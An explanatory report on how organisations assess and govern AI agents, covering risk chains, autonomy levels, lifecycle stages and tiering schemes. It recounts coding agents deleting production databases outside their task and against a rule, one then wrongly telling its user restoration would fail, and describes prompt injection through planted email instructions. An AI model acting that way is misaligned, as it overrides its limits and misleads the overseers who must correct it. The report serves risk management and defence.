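# Enterprise risk assessment for single and multiple AI agents

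## Why AI agents need their own risk assessment

Risk assessment for AI agents means deciding which agents an organisation lets into its systems, what powers they get and who supervises them. Most of its vocabulary comes from risk management in banking, insurance and engineering. Ordinary business software runs the steps its programmers wrote, but an AI agent chooses its own steps while it works, so nobody can know in advance everything it will do. The decision to use an agent despite this uncertainty rests with the deployer, the organisation that puts the agent to work, whether it built the agent or bought it.

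### What an agent is

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the Australian government, divides that software into a harness and a scaffold. The harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and outside services. Together they let the model work in a loop, in which it plans how to make progress on a task, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and plans again. Reid and colleagues do not count software as an agent if it lacks this loop and only sends a model one prompt or a fixed series of prompts, however capable the model is.

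In a hypothetical example, a home insurer uses an agent to handle its claims mailbox. The agent reads each emailed claim, looks up the policy, pays claims up to €500 by itself and passes larger ones to staff. A €320 claim for a burst pipe might take it five turns of the loop: read the email, find the policy, check that it covers water damage, write back for a missing photograph, and pay. If the policy lookup fails, the agent tries something else that nobody has specified in advance.

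The claims agent accesses the mailbox, the policy database and the payment system through one service account, a login assigned to software rather than to an employee. It has only session memory, so it remembers events within one claim but carries nothing over to the next. This stops a misleading email from affecting later claims, but it also means the agent will not notice the same person claiming €490 every week. Its partial logs record lookups and payments but omit the text the agent was reading and its reasoning between those steps. Data-protection law covers the names, addresses and bank details it handles.

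Two or more agents form a multi-agent system if they can affect each other's knowledge or actions. They can do this through messages or through a file they both edit, and two running copies of the same agent count as two agents. A deployer can create such a system by accident. For example, if a policyholder's AI assistant writes the claim email, the insurer's agent is interacting with an agent the insurer does not govern. Reid and colleagues classify multi-agent systems by how much governance their agents share.

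### Risk factors, failures and controls

The risk of a harm depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Assessors estimate this risk both before the deployer applies any controls (inherent risk) and afterwards (residual risk). A claims agent with unrestricted use of the payment system has a high inherent risk. The insurer has to determine whether the €500 limit and any other controls it adds bring the residual risk down to a level it can accept.

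Reid and colleagues set out a causal chain to show where controls can act. It starts with risk factors, which are conditions of a deployment that make a failure more likely but are not failures themselves. Risk factors can lead to failure modes, the specific ways in which a system goes wrong, and these lead to consequences. They write about failures between agents, but the chain works just as well for one agent. For the claims agent, one risk factor is that strangers write its input. A stranger can hide a line in an email that tells the agent to approve the claim. If the agent follows it, the failure mode is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The consequence is money paid out on a false claim.

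Controls come in four kinds. Prevention controls are meant to stop a risk factor from causing a failure. For example, the insurer could have separate software check every claim against a live policy before paying it. Recovery controls detect a failure under way and limit the damage. The insurer could delay payments by a day so that staff have time to cancel them. Assurance activities check whether the other controls work, for example by sending the agent fake claims with planted instructions and counting how many it pays. Foundational controls provide what the others depend on, mainly identity and records.

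The claims agent is weak on that last kind. Its logs are partial, so an employee who finds a bad payment cannot tell whether a planted instruction, a wrong policy record or the model's own error led to it. The service account makes matters worse. Reid and colleagues describe how, when an agent acts through an account that several parties share or that is linked to none of them, investigators can identify the agent at fault and still find no person accountable for it.

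A single control can address several failure modes, though a failure mode may need more than one control. How many are enough depends on the stakes, so the same failure mode can justify heavier controls in one deployment than in another. Reid and colleagues therefore offer a range of controls and leave the deployer to choose among them.

### A deleted database

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database with a single call to Railway, the company's cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the agent had been doing a routine task and that nobody had asked it to delete anything.

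Abdelwahab gave the provider's side on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send the deletion command. The token had account-wide access, the broadest Railway offers. Narrower tokens were available, but Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's API then ran the deletion immediately. If a person had deleted the same data from Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it.

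Farrant (2026) reported in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* that the outage lasted more than 30 hours and that rental businesses lost access to customer records and bookings. Crane at first believed the backups were gone too, but Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had only made them look unavailable. Two days after the incident, Crane confirmed that the data was back. Although each side had a reputation to defend, they agree on the point that matters for risk assessment, which is that the agent took a destructive step outside its task and nothing prevented it.

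The case fits the causal chain closely. The risk factors were a powerful token stored on a disk and an interface that deleted without delay. A token with narrower permissions would have been the prevention control. The recovery control was an undo window, which Railway (2026) had extended to its programming interface by 1 May. By Crane's account, the agent also had safety rules, including one against destructive commands without the user's approval, but it still had the token and broke that rule. Written instructions may make a failure less likely, but they don't remove the agent's ability to cause one.

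Headlines focused on the apology the agent produced when Crane asked for an explanation. Such text is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a model will generate a plausible account on request. In July 2025 an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent then told its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin restored it by hand.

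Neither case provides a failure rate. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases record harms only once they become public, and that firms have reputational reasons not to disclose less visible failures. An assessor can partly estimate severity by listing what an agent can access, but likelihood is much harder to estimate when so few organisations publish their failures.

### Why older assessments break

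Conventional risk management assesses each new activity before it starts, which requires a complete list of activities. No sensible list for a coding agent at a car-rental software company would have included deleting the production database. Reid and colleagues argue that a complete list is impossible even in principle for a general-purpose agent, because such an agent is meant to work out how to do tasks its designers did not foresee. Its behaviour is also not deterministic, so the same request can lead to different steps on different days. Assessors decline to approve behaviour they cannot characterise, so many agents never get past the experimental stage.

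Published risk frameworks do not yet fully cover AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) argues that general frameworks, such as those from the standards bodies NIST and ISO, were not made for agents and are largely voluntary. Banks have had formal rules for assessing models for years, but Liu and colleagues point out that the US guidance on model risk in banking expressly excludes generative and agentic AI. They are introducing their own framework, so they have a reason to find fault with others, but the banking exclusion is still a gap in coverage.

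Organisations usually respond by narrowing the agent until it fits the old assessment. The claims agent was designed this way. It reads, looks up, pays small sums and escalates, and an assessor can examine those activities one at a time. Reid and colleagues accept that narrow agents can be very valuable where decisions are many and similar. However, they are less flexible, which rules out the open-ended "digital worker" that some organisations want. Narrowing also reduces risk only when it limits what the agent can reach. The PocketOS agent had a narrow task, but its token gave it access to the whole account.

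Reid and colleagues raise two alternatives, both as open questions. In the first, the approval process examines the agent's plans instead of the agent itself. A plan is concrete, so a reviewer can judge it without imagining everything else the agent might do. But an agent revises its plan as results come in, so it may not carry out the version that was approved. Reviewers also have to read every plan, and Reid and colleagues describe how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

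The second alternative treats the agent like an apprentice. The agent starts with few powers, and the organisation extends them as evidence of good work builds up, rather than deciding once at the start. Firms come to trust new staff in roughly the same way. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited because an AI cannot be sanctioned or held answerable for its actions. An apprentice who might steal knows they could lose their job for it, which reduces the need for supervision. No comparable deterrent works on an agent, so a person has to answer for what it does.

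The evidence can also go out of date. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes that outside bodies certify how independently an agent may operate, and that the certificate be renewed whenever the agent's model, tools or surroundings change. The same reasoning applies to an agent's track record. If a supplier replaces the agent's model after a year of good conduct, that record partly describes a system that is no longer in use.

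### What firms had deployed by mid-2026

Most deployers had kept to narrow or easily checked work. Reid and colleagues found two dominant patterns. One was internal productivity agents: coding assistants, research agents, and assistants that arrange meetings and bookings. Firms used these where a person could review the output or, for code, a program could test it. The other was customer-facing agents with a tight scope and strict guardrails. These extracted information from submitted documents, or answered queries from a handbook and refused when they found no source for an answer.

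Agents were rarely designed to coordinate with each other. The exception was coding tools, some of which start several worker agents on parts of one job. Elsewhere, agents belonging to different employees might interact through a shared document or calendar without anyone having planned it. Some customer-facing systems chained several components together, but usually each handed off to the next, with only one agent active at a time.

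These findings come from conversations, not a survey. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for consultation on industry practice and describe the result as a snapshot of a fast-moving field. It is good evidence of what cautious firms were comfortable with, but weak evidence of how many agents were running. The claims agent would have fit in at these firms, since Reid and colleagues mention a real counterpart, Allianz's Nemo, which assesses and resolves simple insurance claims within set procedures.

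### Five levels of autonomy

"Tightly scoped" describes what an agent may do, which is separate from how much it does without a person. Feng and colleagues measure the latter by the role that the design leaves to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request; leaves long-term planning to the user | Direct the whole workflow; approve any action the agent suggests |
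| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, with tasks of its own | Edit the plan, divide the work, take over at any moment |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work; asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent, request changes; perhaps no direct takeover |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs sign-off | Approve or refuse; supply passwords; choose beforehand which actions need approval |
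| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and gets round obstacles alone | Read the activity logs; switch the agent off |

Feng's level names are easy to confuse with those in *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues that uses some of the same words for the AI's role rather than the user's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the two scales and shows that "consultant" is level 2 on Morris's, where the AI gives the advice, and level 3 on Feng's, where the user does.

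Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. Even a very capable agent is at level 1 if its developers make it wait for the user at every step. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to carry out intended actions, which depends on the agent's tools. An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has high autonomy and low agency, and it probably couldn't do much harm. At PocketOS, the token gave the agent far more agency than its task needed.

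An agent's level alone is therefore a poor measure of its risk. Feng and colleagues give the example of a level 4 agent that needs only one click of approval to do what a level 5 agent does unaided, and so carries similar risks. The approval protects the deployer only if the person has checked what they are approving, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of level 4.

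Placing the claims agent takes some interpretation, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which here would be the policyholder. The insurer cares about the role of its own claims handler, so the handler has to be treated as the user. Level 4 then fits best, because the €500 limit sets in advance which actions need approval. The handler is an approver for claims above the limit and at most an observer for smaller ones, with only partial logs to review.

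## The stages of an assessment, from proposal to retirement

Different people make decisions about an agent between its proposal and its retirement. Two documents set out this process in detail. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, follows a single deployment from start to finish. AIVSS v0.8 is a system for scoring security flaws in agents, published by the software-security non-profit OWASP, and its implementation guide deals mainly with who may approve a release. Together, the two documents give roughly nine stages.

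| Stage | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Agents already in use; new proposals | IT or security staff, with each agent's owner | A register of agents and owners |
| Description | The business task; the developer's technical documents | Deployment owner | A draft of the agent's scope, powers and controls |
| Rating | The draft; ways the agent could fail | A risk owner or a committee | A risk tier |
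| Testing | Working controls; pass marks set by the tier | Deployment owner, with developers and subject experts | Results for one version of the agent |
| Approval | Draft, tier and test results | Deployment owner and risk owner; a committee for high risks | A signed release or a refusal |
| Limited pilot | The approved agent, with reduced powers | Deployment owner | Evidence from real work |
| Production | The agent with its full approved powers | Operations owner | Logs, alerts and incident reports |
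| Reassessment | A change, an incident or a due date | The people who approved the release | Renewed, changed or withdrawn powers |
| Retirement | A decision to stop or replace the agent | Deployment owner | Revoked access; a new owner for the work |

### Finding the agents already at work

An organisation cannot assess an agent it does not know about. The practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that explaining agents' behaviour starts with a register of which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active.

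Many agents never go through a proposal, because low-code tools let employees with no engineering training build their own. Kroll, a risk consultancy, describes prototypes that reach production because no process exists to catch them. The World Economic Forum would leave such experiments alone until the agent connects to company systems, works across teams or takes an action with serious consequences, and would then put it through the full assessment process. For example, an agent that a claims handler uses only to tidy her own notes could go without an assessment until she connects it to the policy database.

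That rule works only if somebody notices the connection. APRA (2026), the Australian regulator of banks, insurers and pension funds, reviewed a group of large firms in late 2025. It found that many relied on written policy or after-the-fact detection to keep staff within approved tools, and lacked technical restrictions to block the use of unapproved ones.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Although 68% were highly confident that they could see their organisation's agents, 82% had discovered previously unknown ones in the past year. Token Security, which sells software that discovers agents, sponsored the survey and helped write the questions. The 82% is also ambiguous, because firms that search harder will discover more agents. Respondents most often found the agents in internal automation environments (51%) and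 on language-model platforms (47%), so those are sensible places to start a search.

Some organisations do not know whether their employees are using unsanctioned generative AI tools. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 respondents for the software vendor AvePoint, 17.6% did not know, up from 6.3% in 2025.

A register entry can be short. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that it name the agent's owner, state the agent's purpose in one line of the owner's own words, limit permissions to what that purpose requires, and set a date on which the agent stops unless someone renews it. *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle* (2026) goes further by using the register to control which agents can advance to approval. Each agent enters as a draft before anyone has evaluated it. Software checks its test scores before submitting it for approval, and demotes it if later scores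 fall too low. This design, built on Amazon's cloud, cannot control an agent that an employee builds somewhere else.

### Describing the agent

In the World Economic Forum's process, the deployer first checks whether the job needs an agent. An agent makes sense if people can state the goal and the limits but cannot specify every step in advance. If they can specify the steps, ordinary automation is safer and easier to maintain. For example, ordinary automation suits checking whether a policy is active, while an agent could decide what evidence to request about a strange leak.

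The deployer then fills in an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP). Developers' documents, such as model cards and agent cards, describe what a system can do. The ACAP adds what the organisation allows it to do in one workflow, so an insurer that used the same agent for claims and for sales would need two profiles. Developers supply the technical facts, including model versions and known limitations, while the business side defines the agent's role and powers. A short profile for the claims agent could look like this:

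| ACAP section | What it records | Entry for the claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Purpose, boundaries, escalation triggers, named owner | Settles emailed home claims up to €500 and passes larger ones to staff. Owner: head of home claims |
| B. Operating context | Workflow, users, systems, data, jurisdictions | Claims mailbox, policy database, payment system. Handles names, addresses and bank details under data-protection law |
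| C. Authority and consequential events | Permitted, conditional and prohibited actions; the check on each serious one | Permitted: read claims, look up policies, request documents, pay up to €500. Conditional: larger payments, which a handler releases. Prohibited: changing policy records. Every payment is a consequential event |
| D. Controls and enforcement | The technical means behind each limit; logging; shutdown | The payment system rejects any payment above €500 from the agent's service account. Staff can suspend the account. Logs are partial |
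| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Tests and pass marks for release; evidence needed for wider powers | Past claims with known outcomes; fake claims with planted instructions. A higher limit needs new results |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Live signals, incident history, record of versions | Daily total paid, repeat claimants, model version at release |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approvers, review dates, triggers for a new review | Head of home claims and a risk officer; review every six months and after any material change |

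Filling in the profile shows that the claims agent's partial logs are inadequate. The World Economic Forum treats section D as complete at the design stage only if staff will be able to trace every consequential event, so the insurer has to fix the logging before the profile can pass its first gate. The profile lists repeat claimants under monitoring because the agent cannot spot them.

The profile develops over three phases. During system design and assessment, the deployer completes sections A to C, designs the controls and tests in D and E, and names the approvers for G. The phase ends when the deployment owner and the accountable risk owner approve the draft. In the prepare-and-deploy phase, engineers build the controls, testers run the evaluations, monitoring starts and the approvers sign the release. The monitor-and-improve phase lasts as long as the agent runs, and managers may widen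 the agent's powers only with new evidence and signatures. Under the playbook, deployers move from pilot to scale by repeating these phases for each deployment. Since every profile has the same fields, managers can compare a claims agent with a purchasing agent.

The playbook draws on workshops and interviews, and it presents faster deployment and lower risk as intended outcomes, not measured ones. A profile is also limited by the information the firm has. APRA found that when AI is built into a supplier's software, the firm using it may know little about the underlying models and training data. An insurer that buys its claims agent may therefore have to leave parts of the profile blank.

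### Rating the deployment

The risk rating comes after the technical design, because the same agent carries different risks depending on its tools, its memory and the checks on its actions. The World Economic Forum assigns the rating to one accountable risk owner. OWASP assigns it to an AI Risk Classification Committee drawn from security, privacy, compliance and platform engineering. The committee rates each system as High, Moderate or Low risk before deployment and again at major changes.

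The committee combines AIVSS scores with its own judgement, and the guide does not tie scores to classes, so two firms could class the same agent differently. The guide's list of typical committee members also leaves out business staff, such as the people at the insurer who know what a false burst-pipe claim looks like.

Rating deployments one at a time can hide a risk that they share. The World Economic Forum warns that many of an organisation's agents may run on the same foundation model, so a single flaw in it can affect them all at once. Shared tools and scaffolding create the same problem. Suppose the insurer has twelve low-risk agents on one model, and an attacker finds a phrasing that makes the model obey instructions in emails. Each agent may deserve its low rating on its own, but all twelve could fail in the same week, leaving more work than the staff who could cover for a single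 agent can handle.

The playbook's response is to authorise and monitor each deployment separately. That limits the damage each agent can do but does not identify which agents are affected, so the insurer's register also needs a searchable field for the model and its version. The insurer may also be unable to switch models quickly. APRA found that some firms depended heavily on one provider and that few had tested a way to replace a critical provider.

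### Testing, approval and the pilot

Testing happens in a sandbox, a copy of the working environment in which the agent can do nothing irreversible. The World Economic Forum wants staff to practise their own tasks there too, including alerts, escalation and rollback. The results apply only to the configuration tested. Even good results can mislead, because a sandbox cannot reproduce the full complexity of live work and an agent may behave deceptively during evaluation.

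OWASP treats the general rules separately from individual releases. A senior AI Governance Board decides which classes of agent the organisation authorises, whether they may run in development, testing or production, and what minimum controls each tier needs. Its members include the heads of security, legal, risk and privacy, a leader who can judge effects on people and the organisation, and someone from the business, such as a product head, who owns the rules the agent will apply.

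The risk class then determines how a particular agent gets approved:

- A high-risk agent needs approval from a small release committee, or at a similar checkpoint, before it enters production. The classification can also lead to extra attack testing, further checks of the controls, a requirement for human approval of actions, or escalation to the board.
- A low-risk agent can take a streamlined path.
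- For a moderate-risk agent, the guide says only that review should deepen as risk rises, so the organisation has to set the rule itself.

The gate exists so that someone with enough authority knowingly accepts the risk. OWASP also describes a policy engineer who turns the assessment into enforced limits, such as which tools the agent can use and how long it keeps information. PocketOS lacked that link between a written rule and a technical limit.

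Approval fails when the approvers do not understand what they are signing. APRA found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries and did not sufficiently examine risks such as unpredictable model behaviour. Approvers can also disagree, so the World Economic Forum advises deciding in advance how to escalate a dispute between the operations owner and the risk owner.

In the playbook, every first release works much like a pilot, with conservative settings and limited permissions, although neither document makes the pilot a separate phase. Early projects should involve work where mistakes are minor and reversible. The insurer could have the claims agent prepare payments for four weeks while a handler releases each one, then let it pay up to €100 by itself, and only later up to €500. The handler's corrections would provide an error rate on real claims.

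A pilot can still be too easy. A four-week pilot in June provides little evidence of how the agent will handle a January freeze, when burst-pipe claims pile up. Fraudsters also have little reason to study an agent that cannot yet pay anyone, so a clean pilot is weak evidence that the agent will handle fraud well.

### Keeping watch in production

Once the agent is live, a named operations owner supervises it and intervenes when it exceeds its authority. The World Economic Forum wants records complete enough to reconstruct each consequential event, including the sources and tools the agent used, the check performed, who approved the action and what followed. Some behavior calls for immediate containment, such as accumulating unusual data or credentials, or trying to influence what supervisors see. *Who Can Say No?* adds that the record should come from the system that monitors the agent, never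 from the agent itself.

Many organisations are not ready to intervene quickly. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 professionals. Only 12% reported a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 56% did not know how long it would take to halt one in a security incident. The questions covered AI systems in general. Respondents who did not know the halt time may have colleagues who do, but the person on call during an incident needs to know it.

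### Why a rating goes stale

A rating describes one configuration of an agent in one setting. The agent and the setting both change after the approvers have signed. Going by the World Economic Forum and OWASP guidance, the insurer should reassess the claims agent after any of these:

- A new tool. If the agent could change bank details, a planted instruction could redirect legitimate payments as well as trigger false ones.
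- New data or memory. If the agent kept memories across claims, one malicious email could affect later ones.
- A model update. The test results belong to the old model.
- More autonomy. Raising the limit to €2,000 would quadruple the largest single payment and take handlers out of claims they now check.
- A new setting. Claims from a second country would bring different laws and perhaps another language.
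- An incident, a drift in behaviour or a new attack technique. An agent can become riskier without any change to the agent itself.
- A scheduled review, which can catch changes nobody reported.

Firms can easily miss model updates because the supplier may make them. APRA saw little evidence of contract terms covering these updates. It also found firms relying on checks at a single point in time, which suit AI systems poorly because the systems' behaviour can degrade.

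A full reassessment after every change would overwhelm the assessors. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore sorts changes by their effect on what the agent may do. A new greeting in the claims agent's emails would not affect its authorisation. A change to the rules for checking a policy could affect whether a particular payment goes through, but would not change the agent's overall powers. A higher payment limit would change those powers. The same sorting applies to changes that arise while the agent works, such as revised memories or learned skills, so a deployer needs to watch for these as well as for updates its engineers install.

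Old logs can sometimes reduce the need for new tests. *agent-risk* (2026) works out when they contain enough evidence to approve a change, provided nothing else changes and the agent does not anticipate the change. In a command-line sandbox, logs alone were not enough to decide on either of two proposed gates. Rerunning only the unsettled parts led to the same decisions as a live test and used half as many agent calls.

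Replaying logs settled none of 99 episodes involving a new model release. A log records what the old model did, and a new model may act differently from the first step. The experiments used a single family of open-weight models, but the same problem would apply to the claims agent, so the insurer needs to run new tests after a model update.

### Retiring an agent

Switching off an agent does not cancel its credentials. Kroll calls forgotten agents with valid credentials and no owner "ghost agents". If the insurer replaced its claims agent but left the old service account open, that account could still read bank details and make payments of up to €500. An intruder who found its password in an old configuration file could use it, much as the agent at PocketOS used a token it found on a disk. The payments would look routine, and the alerts might go to a team that no longer handles claims. The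 old agent might also still run on a schedule and pay claims that its replacement had already paid.

The World Economic Forum treats retirement as a controlled change. Staff disable the agent's tools, remove its credentials, close any automated processes that depend on it and hand its tasks to a person or a successor system, recording each step in the profile. Revoking a shared account may break other software, which tempts staff to leave the account open. Giving each agent its own account avoids this problem.

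*Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance's full report on the survey of 418 professionals, found that only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning agents and just 19% were highly confident that they retired agents fully. Token Security has a commercial interest in those figures too, but APRA, which does not sell such software, also found weak controls over decommissioning.

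The expiry date proposed in *Who Can Say No?* would stop an agent unless its owner renews it, provided that the agent's credentials also expire. But an owner who forgets to renew a useful agent could leave the claims mailbox unattended, so the insurer would need reminders and staff ready to take over.

### How many organisations work this way

The 2026 surveys measure agent inventories only indirectly. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 59% of respondents clearly documented what their agents were for and 68% reviewed agents' permissions. Only 21% had a formal retirement process, so organisations seem to put more care into the start of an agent's life than the end. But a permission review covers only the agents an organisation knows about, and most of these respondents had recently found agents they hadn't known about.

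Deloitte's *AI agents scaling faster* reports a larger survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for AI agents. All the respondents were directly involved in their organisation's AI programme, so they were partly judging their own work.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) cites a survey in which 14.4% of technical teams reported that agents go live with full security and IT approval. This figure counts teams rather than agents, and an agent without full approval may still have had some review, so the paper goes too far in inferring that the overwhelming majority of agents enter production without adequate review.

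EIOPA (2026), the EU's insurance supervisor, received responses from 347 insurers in 25 countries and found nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI. Nearly half had a dedicated AI policy, almost double the share in 2023, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*. But a policy is easier to adopt than a working process. APRA found that most of the firms it reviewed accepted that existing rules applied to AI, but few had put governance into practice.

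## Rating a proposed deployment by tier or by expected loss

The World Economic Forum and OWASP say who should rate an agent but leave much of the method to the organisation. The organisation can score features of the deployment and convert the scores into a tier, which determines the controls, or it can estimate how often the agent will cause a loss and how large each loss will be. Tiers are quicker and need no loss data, but they can hide differences that matter to an insurer deciding which controls to pay for.

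### Twelve scores and three tiers

TrustX Agent Risk Classification (ARC), which Liu and colleagues published in July 2026, is a tiering instrument for agents. The assessor picks one of Feng's five autonomy levels and scores the deployment from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. A separate checklist of six properties, such as pursuing a goal and adapting to feedback, shows how agentic the system is but doesn't affect its tier. The last column below gives plausible scores for the claims agent.

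| Dimension | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts; a person can intervene | No real-time oversight | 2 |
| Decision scope | One task | A domain or function | The whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chained steps with possible knock-on effects | Continuous autonomous feedback loops | 2 |
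| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Full authority to execute transactions | 3 |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Cross-domain or third-party systems | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Session memory | Long-term memory | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None, or cascading effects | 2 |
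| Control authority | Stands alone | Supervises other agents | Orchestrates fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or "crown-jewel" data | 3 |
| Aggregation risk | None | Limited | Across sessions or by inference | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | Several controlled outputs | Multi-tool or external paths | 2 |

The total is 24 and the average 2.0. The claims agent scores 3 for making payments, dealing with the public and reading regulated personal data. Another assessor might say that a €500 limit is less than full authority to execute transactions, or that emailing claimants counts as an external path for data.

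Liu and colleagues convert the scores into a tier as follows:

- Tier 1 (low): every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- Tier 2 (medium): the highest score is 2, or the average is 1.5 or more. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 also lift a borderline case from low to medium.
- Tier 3 (high): any dimension scores 3, or the autonomy level is 5.

The claims agent is therefore in Tier 3. Liu and colleagues call this the "critical dimension" approach, because a single high score determines the tier, however low the other scores are. They likewise assign a group of agents the tier of its riskiest member.

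Each tier has its own controls. Typical Tier 1 controls are documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. In Tier 2, the deployer also sets boundaries for the model's behaviour, installs a kill switch and monitors more closely. Tier 3 requires third-party validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the deployment. A final checklist on matters such as personal data and payments can add controls but cannot change the tier.

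### The highest score decides

The average in these rules never changes the tier. Because the lowest possible score is 1, an average of 1.5 requires at least one dimension to score 2 or more, and that score already rules out Tier 1. Liu and colleagues say they included averaging to separate low from medium risk, but an assessor could read the tier from the highest score and the autonomy level alone.

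This makes Tier 1 almost impossible to reach. There are 531,441 ways to fill in twelve scores from 1 to 3. Ignoring the autonomy level, one of them leads to Tier 1, 4,095 lead to Tier 2, and the rest, about 99%, lead to Tier 3. Real agents are not spread evenly over those combinations, but Tier 1 also requires that an agent have no memory, even within a session. That excludes any agent that observes a result and plans its next step, because it has to remember what it has just done.

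Liu and colleagues scored a typical configuration of each of seven kinds of system. These profiles are illustrations, not assessments of real products.

| Type of system | Autonomy level | Total | Average | Highest-scoring dimensions | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 5 | 28 | 2.33 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity (all 3) | 3 |
| Tool-using agent | 3 | 25 | 2.08 | System reach, data egress paths (both 3) | 3 |
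| Physical agent | 5 | 23 | 1.92 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility (all 3) | 3 |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 17 | 1.42 | Data sensitivity (3) | 3 |
| Transaction agent | 3 | 15 | 1.25 | Autonomy, persistence, data sensitivity (all 2) | 2 |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete) | 1 | 14 | 1.17 | Persistence, data sensitivity (both 2) | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 14 | 1.17 | Persistence, data sensitivity (both 2) | 2 |

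Four profiles are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. The autocomplete tool only suggests code, and a programmer has to accept each suggestion. In their guide to coding assistants, Liu and colleagues expect such a tool to be in Tier 1, but their scoring puts it in Tier 2 because it keeps the session in memory and may see confidential source code.

The transaction agent profile is the closest match to the claims agent, since Liu and colleagues include claims and payments among its uses. They describe it as executing transactions but give it an action authority of 1, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. An action authority of 3 would move the profile to Tier 3. The claims agent's total score is 24 and the profile's is 15, although they do much the same job. An insurer that copied the profile instead of scoring its own agent would place that agent one tier lower.

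### A tier that controls cannot lower

Suppose the insurer requires a handler to release every payment. Action authority might fall only from 3 to 2, because the agent would still write emails and prepare payments. Reversibility might improve from 2 to 1, because the handler could stop a mistake before any money moved. Although this would be the insurer's most expensive control and would lower the total to 22, the agent would stay in Tier 3 because it would still read regulated data.

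Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive. They cite as a counterexample ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features, and they write that it has drastically improved clinical efficiency. They answer that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one. They add that early warnings give developers time to build guardrails, and they expect products that ignore governance to fail once binding laws arrive.

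That is a good argument against averaging, because a decision-support tool that reads medical records deserves attention even if its average is only 1.42. It is a weaker argument for having only three tiers. Liu and colleagues say ARC currently works best for financial services and healthcare, where a large share of agents will handle regulated data and go straight to Tier 3. A bank with forty agents in the top tier still has to decide which to examine first. It could rank them by total score, although the tier rule does not use the score this way.

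Liu and colleagues admit that their rating is a static snapshot and that scoring is subjective, so different users may reach different results. Saxena's *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* describes payment agents, used by banks and payment networks, that took on more than they were originally approved to do. At first the agents flagged anomalies for people to act on. Firms then relaxed the confirmation requirements, raised the autonomy thresholds and connected new interfaces. Each change was reasonable, but eighteen months later the firms were governing a high-risk system as if it were still the cautious pilot.

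Reclassification would reveal an increase in risk that moved an agent up from Tier 2, but not an increase for an agent already in the top tier. For example, if the insurer raised the claims agent's limit from €500 to €5,000, all twelve scores could stay the same.

The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance* programme, launched in June 2026, may produce better evidence. U.S. Bank and NatWest are contributing use cases, and the institute licenses the scoring logic openly, so outsiders can test it. The banks' interest in the instrument is not evidence that Tier 3 agents cause more harm than Tier 2 agents.

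### Multiplying four factors

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) is mainly a tool for assessing AI bought from vendors. It has fewer inputs and combines them by multiplication:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the business depends on the system. Autonomy is how far the system can act without approval, and permission is what it can read, change or delegate. Impact is the most harm that one incident could plausibly do. The assessor starts from this worst case and does not estimate how likely it is.

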